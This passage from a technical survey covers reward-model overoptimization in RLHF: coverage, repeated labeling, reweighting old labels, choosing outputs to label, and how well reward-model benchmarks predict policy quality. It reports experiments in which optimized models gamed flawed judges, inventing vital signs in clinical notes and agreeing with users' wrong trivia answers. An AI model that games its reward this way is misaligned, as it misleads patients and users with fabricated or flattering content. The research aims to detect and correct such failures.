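and its regret is at most β log C / t, where C is the starting policy's coverage. For C = 6, β = 1 and a regret of 0.01, this takes about 180 stages. Neither the expected reward nor the coverage gets worse along the way, and a similar guarantee holds if each stage comes close enough to its solution. For policies that are linear in known features up to normalization, Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of several widely used training algorithms need only a polynomial number of samples and steps when they reset the reference. The theory does not cover tasks with many rounds of interaction.

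The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct. When the reward is learned, the resets weaken the protection against overestimates. By the formula above, 180 stages at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single stage at β = 1/180, or about 0.006. In the two-response example, with a fixed reward model, that policy would give the worthless response almost every time. Resets are therefore safer when the developer also collects new labels between stages.

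### Labels, computation and harmful trials

Exploration removes the need for good initial data but has other drawbacks. The number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the reward range or with 1/β, depending on the algorithm. Optimism over a general class of value functions, as in GOLF, is computationally intractable in the worst case. The learner also has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad.

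If the new response in the example at the start of this section had been worthless instead of worth 1, its optimistic score would have fallen below the familiar response's 0.53 only after about 37 ratings. Annotators can judge a chatbot's responses before any user sees them, so each trial requires little more than a label. But an agent that prescribes drugs can learn how well a treatment works only by giving it to patients.

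Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a clinical trial cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges. Cumulative regret counts such harm only as lost reward, which later successes can offset. The survey therefore concentrates on guarantees that the final policy is close to optimal with a stated probability. These guarantees separate the quality of the final policy from the losses during learning, but they do not make exploration safe.

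A developer can also explore before choosing a reward, for example in a simulator, and reuse the data for any reward chosen later. Steier describes this as an upfront investment in coverage. In a tabular problem with S states, A actions and H steps, learning one task takes on the order of SAH³/ε² runs, where ε is the permitted regret, and covering every possible reward takes about S times as many. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a permitted regret of 1 out of a possible 10, one reward takes 200,000 runs and all of them take 10 million, ignoring constants.

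## Repeated labeling and the choice of what to label

Developers who can afford new labels usually collect them in rounds:

1. The developer optimizes a policy against the current reward model.
2. The new policy writes responses to a set of prompts.
3. People, or a model that stands in for them, label these responses.
4. The developer retrains the reward model with the new labels and starts the next round.

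Repeatedly labeling the current policy's responses is DAgger's scheme with reward labels in place of expert actions. Unlike optimistic exploration, it includes no bonus for uncertain responses, so it mainly corrects overestimates that a policy has already exploited.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits a 2022 paper on Anthropic's assistant with introducing repeated labeling for language models, to fix reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses. The summarization team had already added comparisons from optimized policies to its data in 2020. Meta later trained Llama 3 in several rounds.

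### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues used the gold-model design. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The team ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds per method, and compared three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
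|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The latest round, all rounds, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward used for optimization | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score of all rounds' models, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original model, the latest policy, or a point between them | The original model was the most reliable |

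In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at divergences that large however the data were combined, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

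The reward model trained on all the data had four times as many comparisons in the fourth round as in the first. But the reward model trained only on the latest round had the same number of comparisons, the same network and the same source of labels as the first-round model, and it still performed much better. The two differed in which responses received labels. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of coverage better than the early experiments with fixed reward models did, although it uses only four seeds.

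Restarting from the original model discards the previous round's optimization, but continuing from the latest policy did worse. After a second round of overoptimization, these policies' average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimized runs still did not recover.

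The loop is not guaranteed to converge, that is, to reach a reward model that retraining after optimization would reproduce. A theorem gives conditions for convergence, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the distribution of responses. Optimization can violate this condition. In the earlier example with two responses, with β = 0.05, raising the worthless response's score from 1.4 to 1.6 raises its probability from 23% to 94%.

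Comparisons introduce another difficulty, because both responses in a pair come from the same round's policy. If successive policies wrote entirely different responses, responses from different rounds would never be compared, and the ambiguity described earlier would arise. In practice, successive policies overlap and the reward model generalizes between their responses. Pairing each new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO does, would link the rounds directly.

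### Reweighting the labels already collected

New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes reusing the old ones. Its method, OCRM, applies the standard correction for covariate shift. When the developer retrains the reward model, each recorded comparison gets the weight

w = [π(y₊ | x) π(y₋ | x)] / [π_ref(y₊ | x) π_ref(y₋ | x)],

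where π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that wrote the recorded responses. By a change of measure, the weighted average loss on the old comparisons equals the expected loss on comparisons from the current policy.

Weighting the recorded responses is useful when the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly. Suppose responses of one to five sentences are worth 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the reward model can only add a fixed amount per sentence. If most recorded responses have one to three sentences, the model learns to add 1 per sentence, and the policy writes longer and longer responses. If the weights favor the few recorded responses of three to five sentences, the model learns to subtract 1 per sentence. The weighted model is wrong about shorter responses but right about the longer ones the policy now writes. When the reward model can represent the true reward, ordinary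 training already converges to it wherever there are enough data, so weighting has no such advantage.

Weights cannot replace missing labels. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so the formula is always defined, and with unlimited data the weighted estimate converges to the best reward model for the current policy. With finite data, however, the error bound is proportional to W/√n, where W is the largest weight and n is the number of comparisons. Suppose the policy always gives a response that has a probability of 0.0001 in the data. A pair containing that response twice then has a weight of 100 million, and W/√n falls to 1 only after 10¹⁶ comparisons. That pair also provides no information about preferences, because it compares the response with itself. Learning how the response compares with another requires labeling a pair that contains both.

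To limit the noise from extreme weights, the language-model experiments cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power of 0.001. No weight can then exceed about 1.002, so the weights mostly reduce the influence of pairs the current policy would hardly ever write. For example, a pair that has become e³⁰⁰ times rarer gets a weight of 0.74.

OCRM also makes the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty each time it retrains the reward model. On the Reddit summarization task, a gold reward model preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 73.6% of the time after three stages, averaged over three seeds. The figure for standard reinforcement learning was 62.9%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%, based on a single run. The gains were smaller for a chatbot, for example from 66.1% to 69.5%.

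In another single run on the summarization task, about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the policy move further from its starting point rather than from the weights. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Like the earlier resets of the reference policy, moving the reference weakens the protection against overestimates, and reweighting cannot restore that protection for responses that have no labels.

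### Choosing outputs to label before optimization

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask where a small number of labels would be most useful. They start with a cheap *judge*, such as a language model that scores outputs against a written rubric. The developer then corrects the judge before optimization, using n outputs labeled by an expert. These labels are expensive because the expert might be a physician reviewing a clinical note.

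Write ρ for the distribution from which the developer draws the outputs to label, r for the true reward and r̂ for the corrected judge. The theorem bounds regret on the KL-regularized objective:

Regularized regret ≤ C(ρ) × Var_ρ(r̂ − r) / (2β).

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on outputs from ρ, ignoring any constant shift. For each t from 0 to 1, π_t is the KL-regularized optimal policy for the interpolated reward (1 − t)r̂ + tr. C(ρ) is the largest density ratio of any π_t to ρ.

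The proof starts from the earlier fact that a policy's regularized regret is β times its KL divergence from the best regularized policy. For the policies that are optimal for r̂ and r, this divergence equals

(1/β²) × ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_π_t(r̂ − r) dt.

By a change of measure, each variance under π_t is at most C(ρ) times the variance under ρ. The theorem follows because the integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The bound is quadratic in the reward error, as in Wu and colleagues' analysis of greedy optimization.

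Changing ρ alone does not necessarily make the bound small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the policy gives the worthless response 69% of the time. If ρ is the base model's distribution, C is about 6,900 and the variance is 0.0004, so the bound is 13.8. If ρ gives the two responses equal probability, C falls to 2 but the variance rises to 1, and the bound is still 10. The actual regularized regret is about 1.26 in both cases. The even split helps once labeling begins, because the developer expects to see the worthless response after two labels instead of 10,000, and correcting its score brings the variance to zero.

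The developer does not know r in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues look for the ρ with the best coverage in the worst case. They consider a set of plausible rewards, each with its own optimal policy. The *envelope* of an output is the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They divide each envelope by Z, the sum of all the envelopes, and recommend the resulting probability distribution as ρ.

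Choosing ρ proportional to the envelope minimizes the largest density ratio. For any ρ, the largest ratio of envelope to ρ is at least the average ratio under ρ, which is Z. The two are equal only if the ratio is the same for every output, so ρ must be proportional to the envelope. Yuri Shtarkov proved the underlying result in 1987 for data compression. In research on exploration, Z is called the coverability of the set of policies, and the normalized envelope is the distribution that achieves it.

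The plausible rewards in their method are those close to the judge. Their difference from it has a standard deviation of at most M under the judge-optimized policy and a range of at most S. The envelope then depends only on q, the probability of an output under that policy:

envelope = q / [q + (1 − q) exp(−σ/β)], where σ is the smaller of M/√(q(1 − q)) and S.

The formula raises the probabilities of outputs that are rare under the judge-optimized policy. For example, if exp(σ/β) = 100, an output with q = 0.5 has an envelope of 0.99 and one with q = 0.001 has an envelope of 0.09. The first output is 500 times as likely as the second under that policy, but its envelope is only 11 times as large.

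To sample from this distribution, the developer can draw outputs from the judge-optimized policy and accept the rare ones more often. This can be very slow when S/β is large. In one of the team's simulations, this would have taken about 240,000 draws per accepted output. The developer can instead train a sampler with a bonus for rare outputs, which worked in small simulations but has not yet been shown to scale to language models.

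### K rare mistakes

A simple example shows how much the choice of ρ can matter. It has one good output with a true reward of 0 and K bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a positive score. The base model produces bad outputs with total probability p, divided equally among them. Labeling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

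Let K = 100, p = 0.01 and the judge's score for bad outputs be 1. The judge's average error under the base model is 0.02, but with β = 0.05, a policy optimized against the judge almost always gives a bad output. Even if 99 of the 100 bad outputs have their scores corrected, the policy gives the remaining one more than 99.99% of the time.

The developer must therefore label every bad output at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have one of each kind. If all K kinds are equally common, this takes about K log K draws, because most draws near the end are repeats. Under the base model, only a share p of the draws are bad outputs, so the number of labels is of order (K/p) log K. In the example, the developer needs about 52,000 labels on average.

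If optimization is strong enough to expose the judge's mistakes, the envelope distribution gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)). About 1,500 labels are then enough with 95% probability. With independent draws, no distribution can reduce the number of labels needed below order K log K. Even someone who knew which outputs were bad and drew only from those would need about 520 labels on average.

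The example assumes that a label carries no information about other outputs. A language model can produce so many different bad outputs that even K log K labels would be far too many, so the method can succeed there only if correcting one mistake also corrects similar ones. The envelope also contains harmless rare outputs, because they can't be distinguished from harmful ones until the expert labels them. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, the envelope removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, but needed up to 64 labels when there were 13 good outputs.

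### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested such generalization on clinical notes. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored their completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra's assessments served as the true reward in place of a physician's. For each method, another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes, and the team then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

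The original judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, whether or not the numbers came from the visit. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other invented values, and the judge gave it 18 points out of 18. Such notes were rare before training, so a sample from the base model was unlikely to reveal the problem.

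| After 128 training updates | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight labels on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

These results average three seeds, and the 95% interval for the difference in quality between the two trained models is 0.05 to 0.15. Eight labels were enough because the revised rubric stated a general rule that a note gets zero points for vital signs if it contains invented numbers.

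A second experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, removed the uncertainty about how well a rubric generalizes. A model chose between two answers to a trivia question after the user had suggested the wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before optimization and 37.7% after optimization with β = 0.25. It was still 33.5% after 256 labels on base-model answers, but fell to 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope answers. The set had 58 questions, so there were 116 answers to label. Covering all of them took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model, close to the predicted ratio of 1/p.

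Labeling the judge-optimized policy's own outputs, as in ordinary repeated training, worked at least as well as the envelope in the clinical test and almost as well in the sycophancy test. After 64 updates in the clinical test, 29 of 192 notes contained severe fabrications with base-model labels, compared with four with envelope labels and one with labels on the optimized policy's notes. The last two methods each selected 24 notes for labeling, and 17 of these were the same. In the sycophancy test, labels on the optimized policy's answers reduced the error rate to 4.8%. These experiments strongly support labeling outputs that optimization makes common, but they provide little evidence that the envelope's extra weight on rare outputs matters for language models.

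That extra weight did matter in the simulations with four bad outputs, which the judge scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Optimization with β = 0.5 made the first output so common that the other three rarely received labels. Most of the regret remained after the first output's score was corrected, because the next policy could exploit the output with a score of 5. With 64 labels, the envelope reduced the regret from about 4.0 to less than 0.2. Repeated training could also correct these mistakes, but it might need a new round for each one.

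Sampling from the envelope can also find good outputs that the judge underrates and optimization has made rare, but only within the limits set by M and S. The theorem requires both the true reward and the corrected judge to lie within these limits, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this. If exp(S/β) is 100, an output with a probability of one in a billion under the judge-optimized policy has an envelope value of at most one in ten million, so the developer will almost never see it, however good it is. In the clinical experiment, the team chose S so that the sampler would accept about 80% of its draws, rather than from evidence about the size of the judge's errors. This kept the envelope close to the judge-optimized policy and helps explain why the two methods selected so many of the same notes.

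### Labeling where the reward model is uncertain

Another approach is to label the cases about which the reward model is most uncertain. Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, show why uncertainty alone is a poor basis for choosing what to label. In their setting, the learner has a fixed dataset of states and actions without rewards, and can obtain reward labels for only a few. It fits a pessimistic reward model to these labels, uses the model to fill in the missing rewards, and applies offline reinforcement learning.

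For rewards and transitions that are linear in known features, they prove a bound of the form

Regret ≤ (a term that labels cannot change) + 2α/(1 − γ) × √E_π⋆[σ²],

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a case and α scales it into a valid width. The average is over the cases that the best policy visits, as in the earlier guarantees for pessimism. Labels elsewhere help only if they also reduce uncertainty about those cases. In a maze, for example, a corner far from any good route may be highly uncertain, but learning its reward will hardly improve the policy.

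The learner does not know the best policy's route, so the method estimates it from the current policy. It takes the records with the highest estimated values as temporary targets and calculates how strongly each unlabeled record leads toward them. This *reachability* score also gives some weight to the original data in case the value estimates are wrong. The method then labels the record with the highest product of reachability and σ²/(1 + σ²). The second factor is the fraction by which one label would reduce σ², which is 50% for σ = 1 and about 1% for σ = 0.1.

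The following table gives the share of states that needed labels to reach 95% of the return achieved with all rewards, based on 50 trials per method:

| Task | Both factors | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

Choosing what to label by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random in the mazes, where only a few routes lead to the goal, but it helped more with the simulated running robot. Choosing by reachability alone also needed many more labels than the combined score, because early value estimates can favor the wrong targets. The combined method learned its features from data in these tasks, so its success did not depend on the exact linear structure in the theorem. None of the tests involved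 language models.

The envelope uses no estimate of the judge's uncertainty. It assumes that the judge could be wrong by a limited amount on any output, and it is based on how common that error could make the output after optimization. No experiment has compared the envelope directly with uncertainty-guided labeling, but the clinical judge suggests how the two would probably differ. Its rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so repeated scores for a note with invented vital signs would probably agree, and a method that measured uncertainty by disagreement between scores would not select the note for labeling. Optimization still makes such notes more common, so a sample from the optimized policy can reveal the mistake.

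## How often trained reward models meet the worst case

The lower bounds on regret concern the most harmful reward model among those with a small average error. Developers instead train a pretrained language model by gradient descent to predict people's choices, and the resulting reward model may generalize well to responses that nobody labeled. The bounds don't establish how often models trained this way lead to high regret.

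But the optimizer also selects responses with high scores, which favors those the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one unlabeled response in a million. A developer who draws 16 responses per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will encounter one of these about once every 60,000 prompts. An optimizer that in effect compares 10 million responses will almost certainly find one, and will keep it because its score is high. The frequency of bad outcomes therefore depends on how widely the optimizer searches as well as on how the reward model generalizes.

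*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search is often narrow. It analyzes policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, for a single prompt and with exact gradients. These methods weight each response by its current probability, so an overrated response that the policy rarely produces gains probability slowly. In the earlier example with two responses, suppose the worthless one starts at a probability of 0.0001 and scores 1 point more than the good one. If each response has its own parameter, the paper's equations imply that the worthless response takes about 5,000 units of training time (steps times learning rate) to reach a probability of 50%. It would take about 35 units if it started at 1.6%, the share of notes with invented vital signs before training in the clinical experiment.

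The general theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than this calculation. It keeps the policy within one percentage point of the one that the true reward would produce only if the worthless response starts with a probability below 0.00000045. That limit applies to one unit of training time, and each further unit divides it by 22,000. A response can also gain probability when training reinforces others with similar features. If a reward model overrates length, for example, each step toward longer answers makes even longer ones less rare. So rarity protects better against an isolated mistake than against one that training can reach through a series of more common responses.

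### When features help and when they mislead

Generalization can remove the worst case. In the earlier linear example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the first two. With their reward weights of 10 and 1, the unseen response is the worst. Swapping the weights changes the rewards to 1, 5.5 and 10, which makes the unseen response the best.

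The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third. Any linear reward model that ranks the second above the first therefore ranks the third above both, even if the size of its predicted gap is wrong. A policy that always gives the third response has an infinite density ratio and zero regret.

Song and colleagues simulated a larger case with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the best response more likely, even though it was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. The researchers then gave each of 500 responses a separate reward and collected comparisons for only half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the data no longer contained any information about which of them were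 good.

A small change to the features can make the reward model fail in the three-response example. The change adds a third feature, which records whether a response contains an invented figure. This feature is 0 for the two recorded responses and 1 for the unseen one, and its true weight is −20, so the unseen response is worth −10. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons cannot identify a feature's weight if the compared responses have the same value for that feature, and a fit that penalizes large weights leaves the weight at zero. The reward model can therefore be exactly right on the recorded responses and still rank the unseen one first, for a regret of 15.5. Labels on the unseen response would correct this mistake.

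More labels do not help if the features cannot express the true reward. Suppose the model has only the two original features, and a short, a medium and a long answer have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 2, because the long one rambles. Trained on only the short and medium answers, the model predicts 10 for the long one. Trained on equally many ratings of all three, the best linear fit predicts 2.33, 2.83 and 3.33. It still ranks the long answer first, so a policy that picks the top-ranked answer gets 2 instead of 5.5, a regret of 3.5 despite good coverage.

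### A network that has to find the right feature

Neural reward models learn their features from data. Higuchi and colleagues analyze a simple case in which only one feature matters. A vector x stands for a prompt and response, and under the reference policy its d entries are independent and normally distributed. The true reward is g(θ · x), where θ is an unknown direction and g is a polynomial with an upper limit. Labels are true rewards plus bounded noise.

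The reward model is a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron responds to one direction. Training first turns these directions toward θ, then freezes them and fits the output weights by regression on new samples. Both stages weight each sample with label y by exp(y/β), so high-reward samples count more. Each stage has its own β.

The number of samples needed in the first stage depends on the shape of g. A random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the network needs labels that correlate with some low-degree polynomial of θ · x. The labels from g(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 correlate with no polynomial below degree four, so learning normally takes on the order of d³ samples. But the exponential weights introduce powers of the label, and the square of g correlates with a polynomial of degree two, which reduces the requirement to order d, apart from logarithmic factors.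 For d = 1,000, that is about a thousand samples instead of a billion, ignoring constants. If the weights are too extreme at this stage, a few misleading samples dominate. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a value of β that does not depend on d is large enough.

They then compare the learned policy with a target policy, which is optimal for the true reward under a KL penalty of weight β⋆. The learned policy uses a weight of β, and the difference in true reward has three parts:

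- The difference between the penalties contributes at most about |β⋆ − β|/2 when both are small and g is curved like a parabola at its peak.
- The analysis cuts off extreme inputs, which contributes at most a constant times β.
- Errors in the learned reward contribute at most (2M/β) × D × RMSE.

Here M is the largest absolute reward in the allowed range, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error on the reweighted data, ignoring any constant shift. D measures coverage by averaging the square root of C_avg, relative to the reweighted data, along the same kind of path between optimal policies as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound.

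The prediction error depends on how well the neurons match θ and on the numbers of neurons and samples. Regret also depends on β and D. For a parabolic peak, halving β multiplies the sampling part of the bound by 2.6, even if D stays the same. This part falls only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so offsetting the increase takes 45 times as many samples. If the weights come from a preliminary reward model instead of the labels, the general bound worsens faster as β shrinks. With 20 independent directions in the network, offsetting the same halving takes about 17 million times as many samples.

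The reward model here was produced by gradient training, not chosen by an adversary, and many of its neurons learned the right feature. The bound still depends on coverage. The theorems take D as given, so they do not show whether D is usually small for trained networks. Also, a normal distribution covers every direction at least a little, unlike real preference data.

### Does accuracy on a benchmark predict the policy?

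Researchers can test typical reward models directly by taking many trained models and optimizing a policy against each. Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's *accuracy*, which is how often it gives the preferred response the highest score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of flipped labels. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized policies using best-of-n sampling and PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, without a KL penalty. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved.

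In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine leading reward models to choose DPO training pairs from the same pool of responses. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing anonymous language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine scored slightly below the model before DPO, though within the margin of error.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and 17 with PPO, and judged the results on standard tasks. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, treating another reward model as the true reward. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that output written explanations of their verdicts.

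| Study | Optimization method | Correlation between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 (ranks) |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 (ranks) |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Up to 0.77 on their own benchmark; negative on the older RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | No clear relation for scores above about 50 |
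| Shang and colleagues | Policy gradient | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (ranks) |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Accuracy predicts results best when the reward models differ greatly in quality. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, three poor reward models with benchmark scores from 6 to 42 produced policies that scored 38 to 56. Nine better ones that scored 50 to 69 on the benchmark all produced policies that scored about 60. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.25. In *R-Align*, accuracies on one benchmark varied only from 73% to 76%, which also limits how well they could predict results.

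Accuracy also predicts performance better under best-of-n sampling than under reinforcement learning. Poor coverage could explain this, since reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. But the two methods differ in other ways too. For example, reinforcement learning on one prompt can change the policy's answers to others. Malik and colleagues also report results from the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which hides any later decline.

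Wen and colleagues tried drawing test responses from the model they were about to optimize. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. This test did not measure accuracy on the optimized policy's responses. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred test responses ranked near the top by true reward and the rejected ones ranked in the middle.

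Other measures predict policy performance better than average accuracy does. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 when they gave most weight to a reward model's weakest categories of prompts, and they suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any category. In *R-Align*, a score that also checks the reward model's written reasons reaches 0.947 on one benchmark. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.881 between a reward model's risk of failing on altered inputs and the performance of its policies on such inputs.

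### Failures with causes other than coverage

Some of Malik and colleagues' runs differ in only one respect, which helps separate the causes. All the reward models below trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, and PPO always started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1. The second and third rows average two runs.

| Starting network of the reward model | Source of comparisons | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
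|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 59.6 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so training the reward model only on Skywork comparisons left those prompts poorly covered. This lowered the PPO score by 1.4 points compared with using only Tulu comparisons. Starting the reward model from a different network lowered the score by 5.2 points, even with the same comparisons. The Llama-based reward models were better at choosing among 16 responses but worse at guiding PPO. Using the same labeled data keeps the density ratios for any given policy the same, so the difference must come from how the networks generalize or how their scores interact with PPO. Malik and colleagues also found the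 gap with a weaker KL penalty.

A reward model can also fail by scoring the policy's responses too similarly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that this slows policy gradient training, even when the scores rank the responses correctly. Suppose two responses are equally common and their true rewards differ by 1, but their scores differ by only 0.01. The reward model's accuracy is 100%, but with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the best policy for these scores gives the better response only 55% of the time, for a regret of 0.45. Multiplying the scores by 100 would help, but more labels on unusual responses would not. Unlike in overoptimization, the learned and true rewards both barely change.

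Training can stall even when the reward is correct, as in the coverage collapse described earlier. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy settles for a long time on a common response worth 0.8 when the best one, worth 1, is much rarer. A reward model that wrongly scores the common response −1 is less accurate, but it gets the policy to the best response sooner.

A similar effect appeared in training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. Giving half credit for each instruction sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full compliance taught it both. This happened when the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, though in some of those cases partial credit worked better.

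Shang and colleagues also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore ranking mistakes when all the worse responses score below the policy's current average, since the policy is unlikely to move toward those responses. This usually improved the correlations, but they stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to test responses that the initial policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

### A measurement that would separate the causes

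Three training runs with the same optimizer, number of steps and spread of scores would show how much of a failure is due to coverage:

| Run | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| A | A reward model trained on the original labels |
| B | The same network with the same number of labels, but on responses from the policies that optimization passes through |
| C | The true reward |

The gain in true reward from A to B measures the effect of coverage. The gain from B to C measures the combined effect of noisy labels, limited capacity and unsuitable features. Any regret left in C comes from the optimizer. Run B may need several rounds of labeling, because correcting one mistake can send the policy toward another.

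Run B would recover all 15.5 of the regret in the example with the invented figure, but none in the example with the long answer, because the features cannot express the true reward.

The experiment is feasible when a larger reward model takes the place of people. Wolf and colleagues' comparison of first-round and fourth-round reward models comes close to runs A and B, but it used a small policy and only four seeds. Run C is impractical with human labelers, but people can still rate the optimized policy's responses to measure how much the reward model overrates them. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 around the reward model's predictions, 400 ratings would give the average overestimate with a standard error of 0.05. Repeating this after run B would show how much of the overestimate the new labels had removed. None of the benchmark studies varied only the choice of labeled responses,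 so we cannot tell from their correlations how much of the failure is due to coverage.
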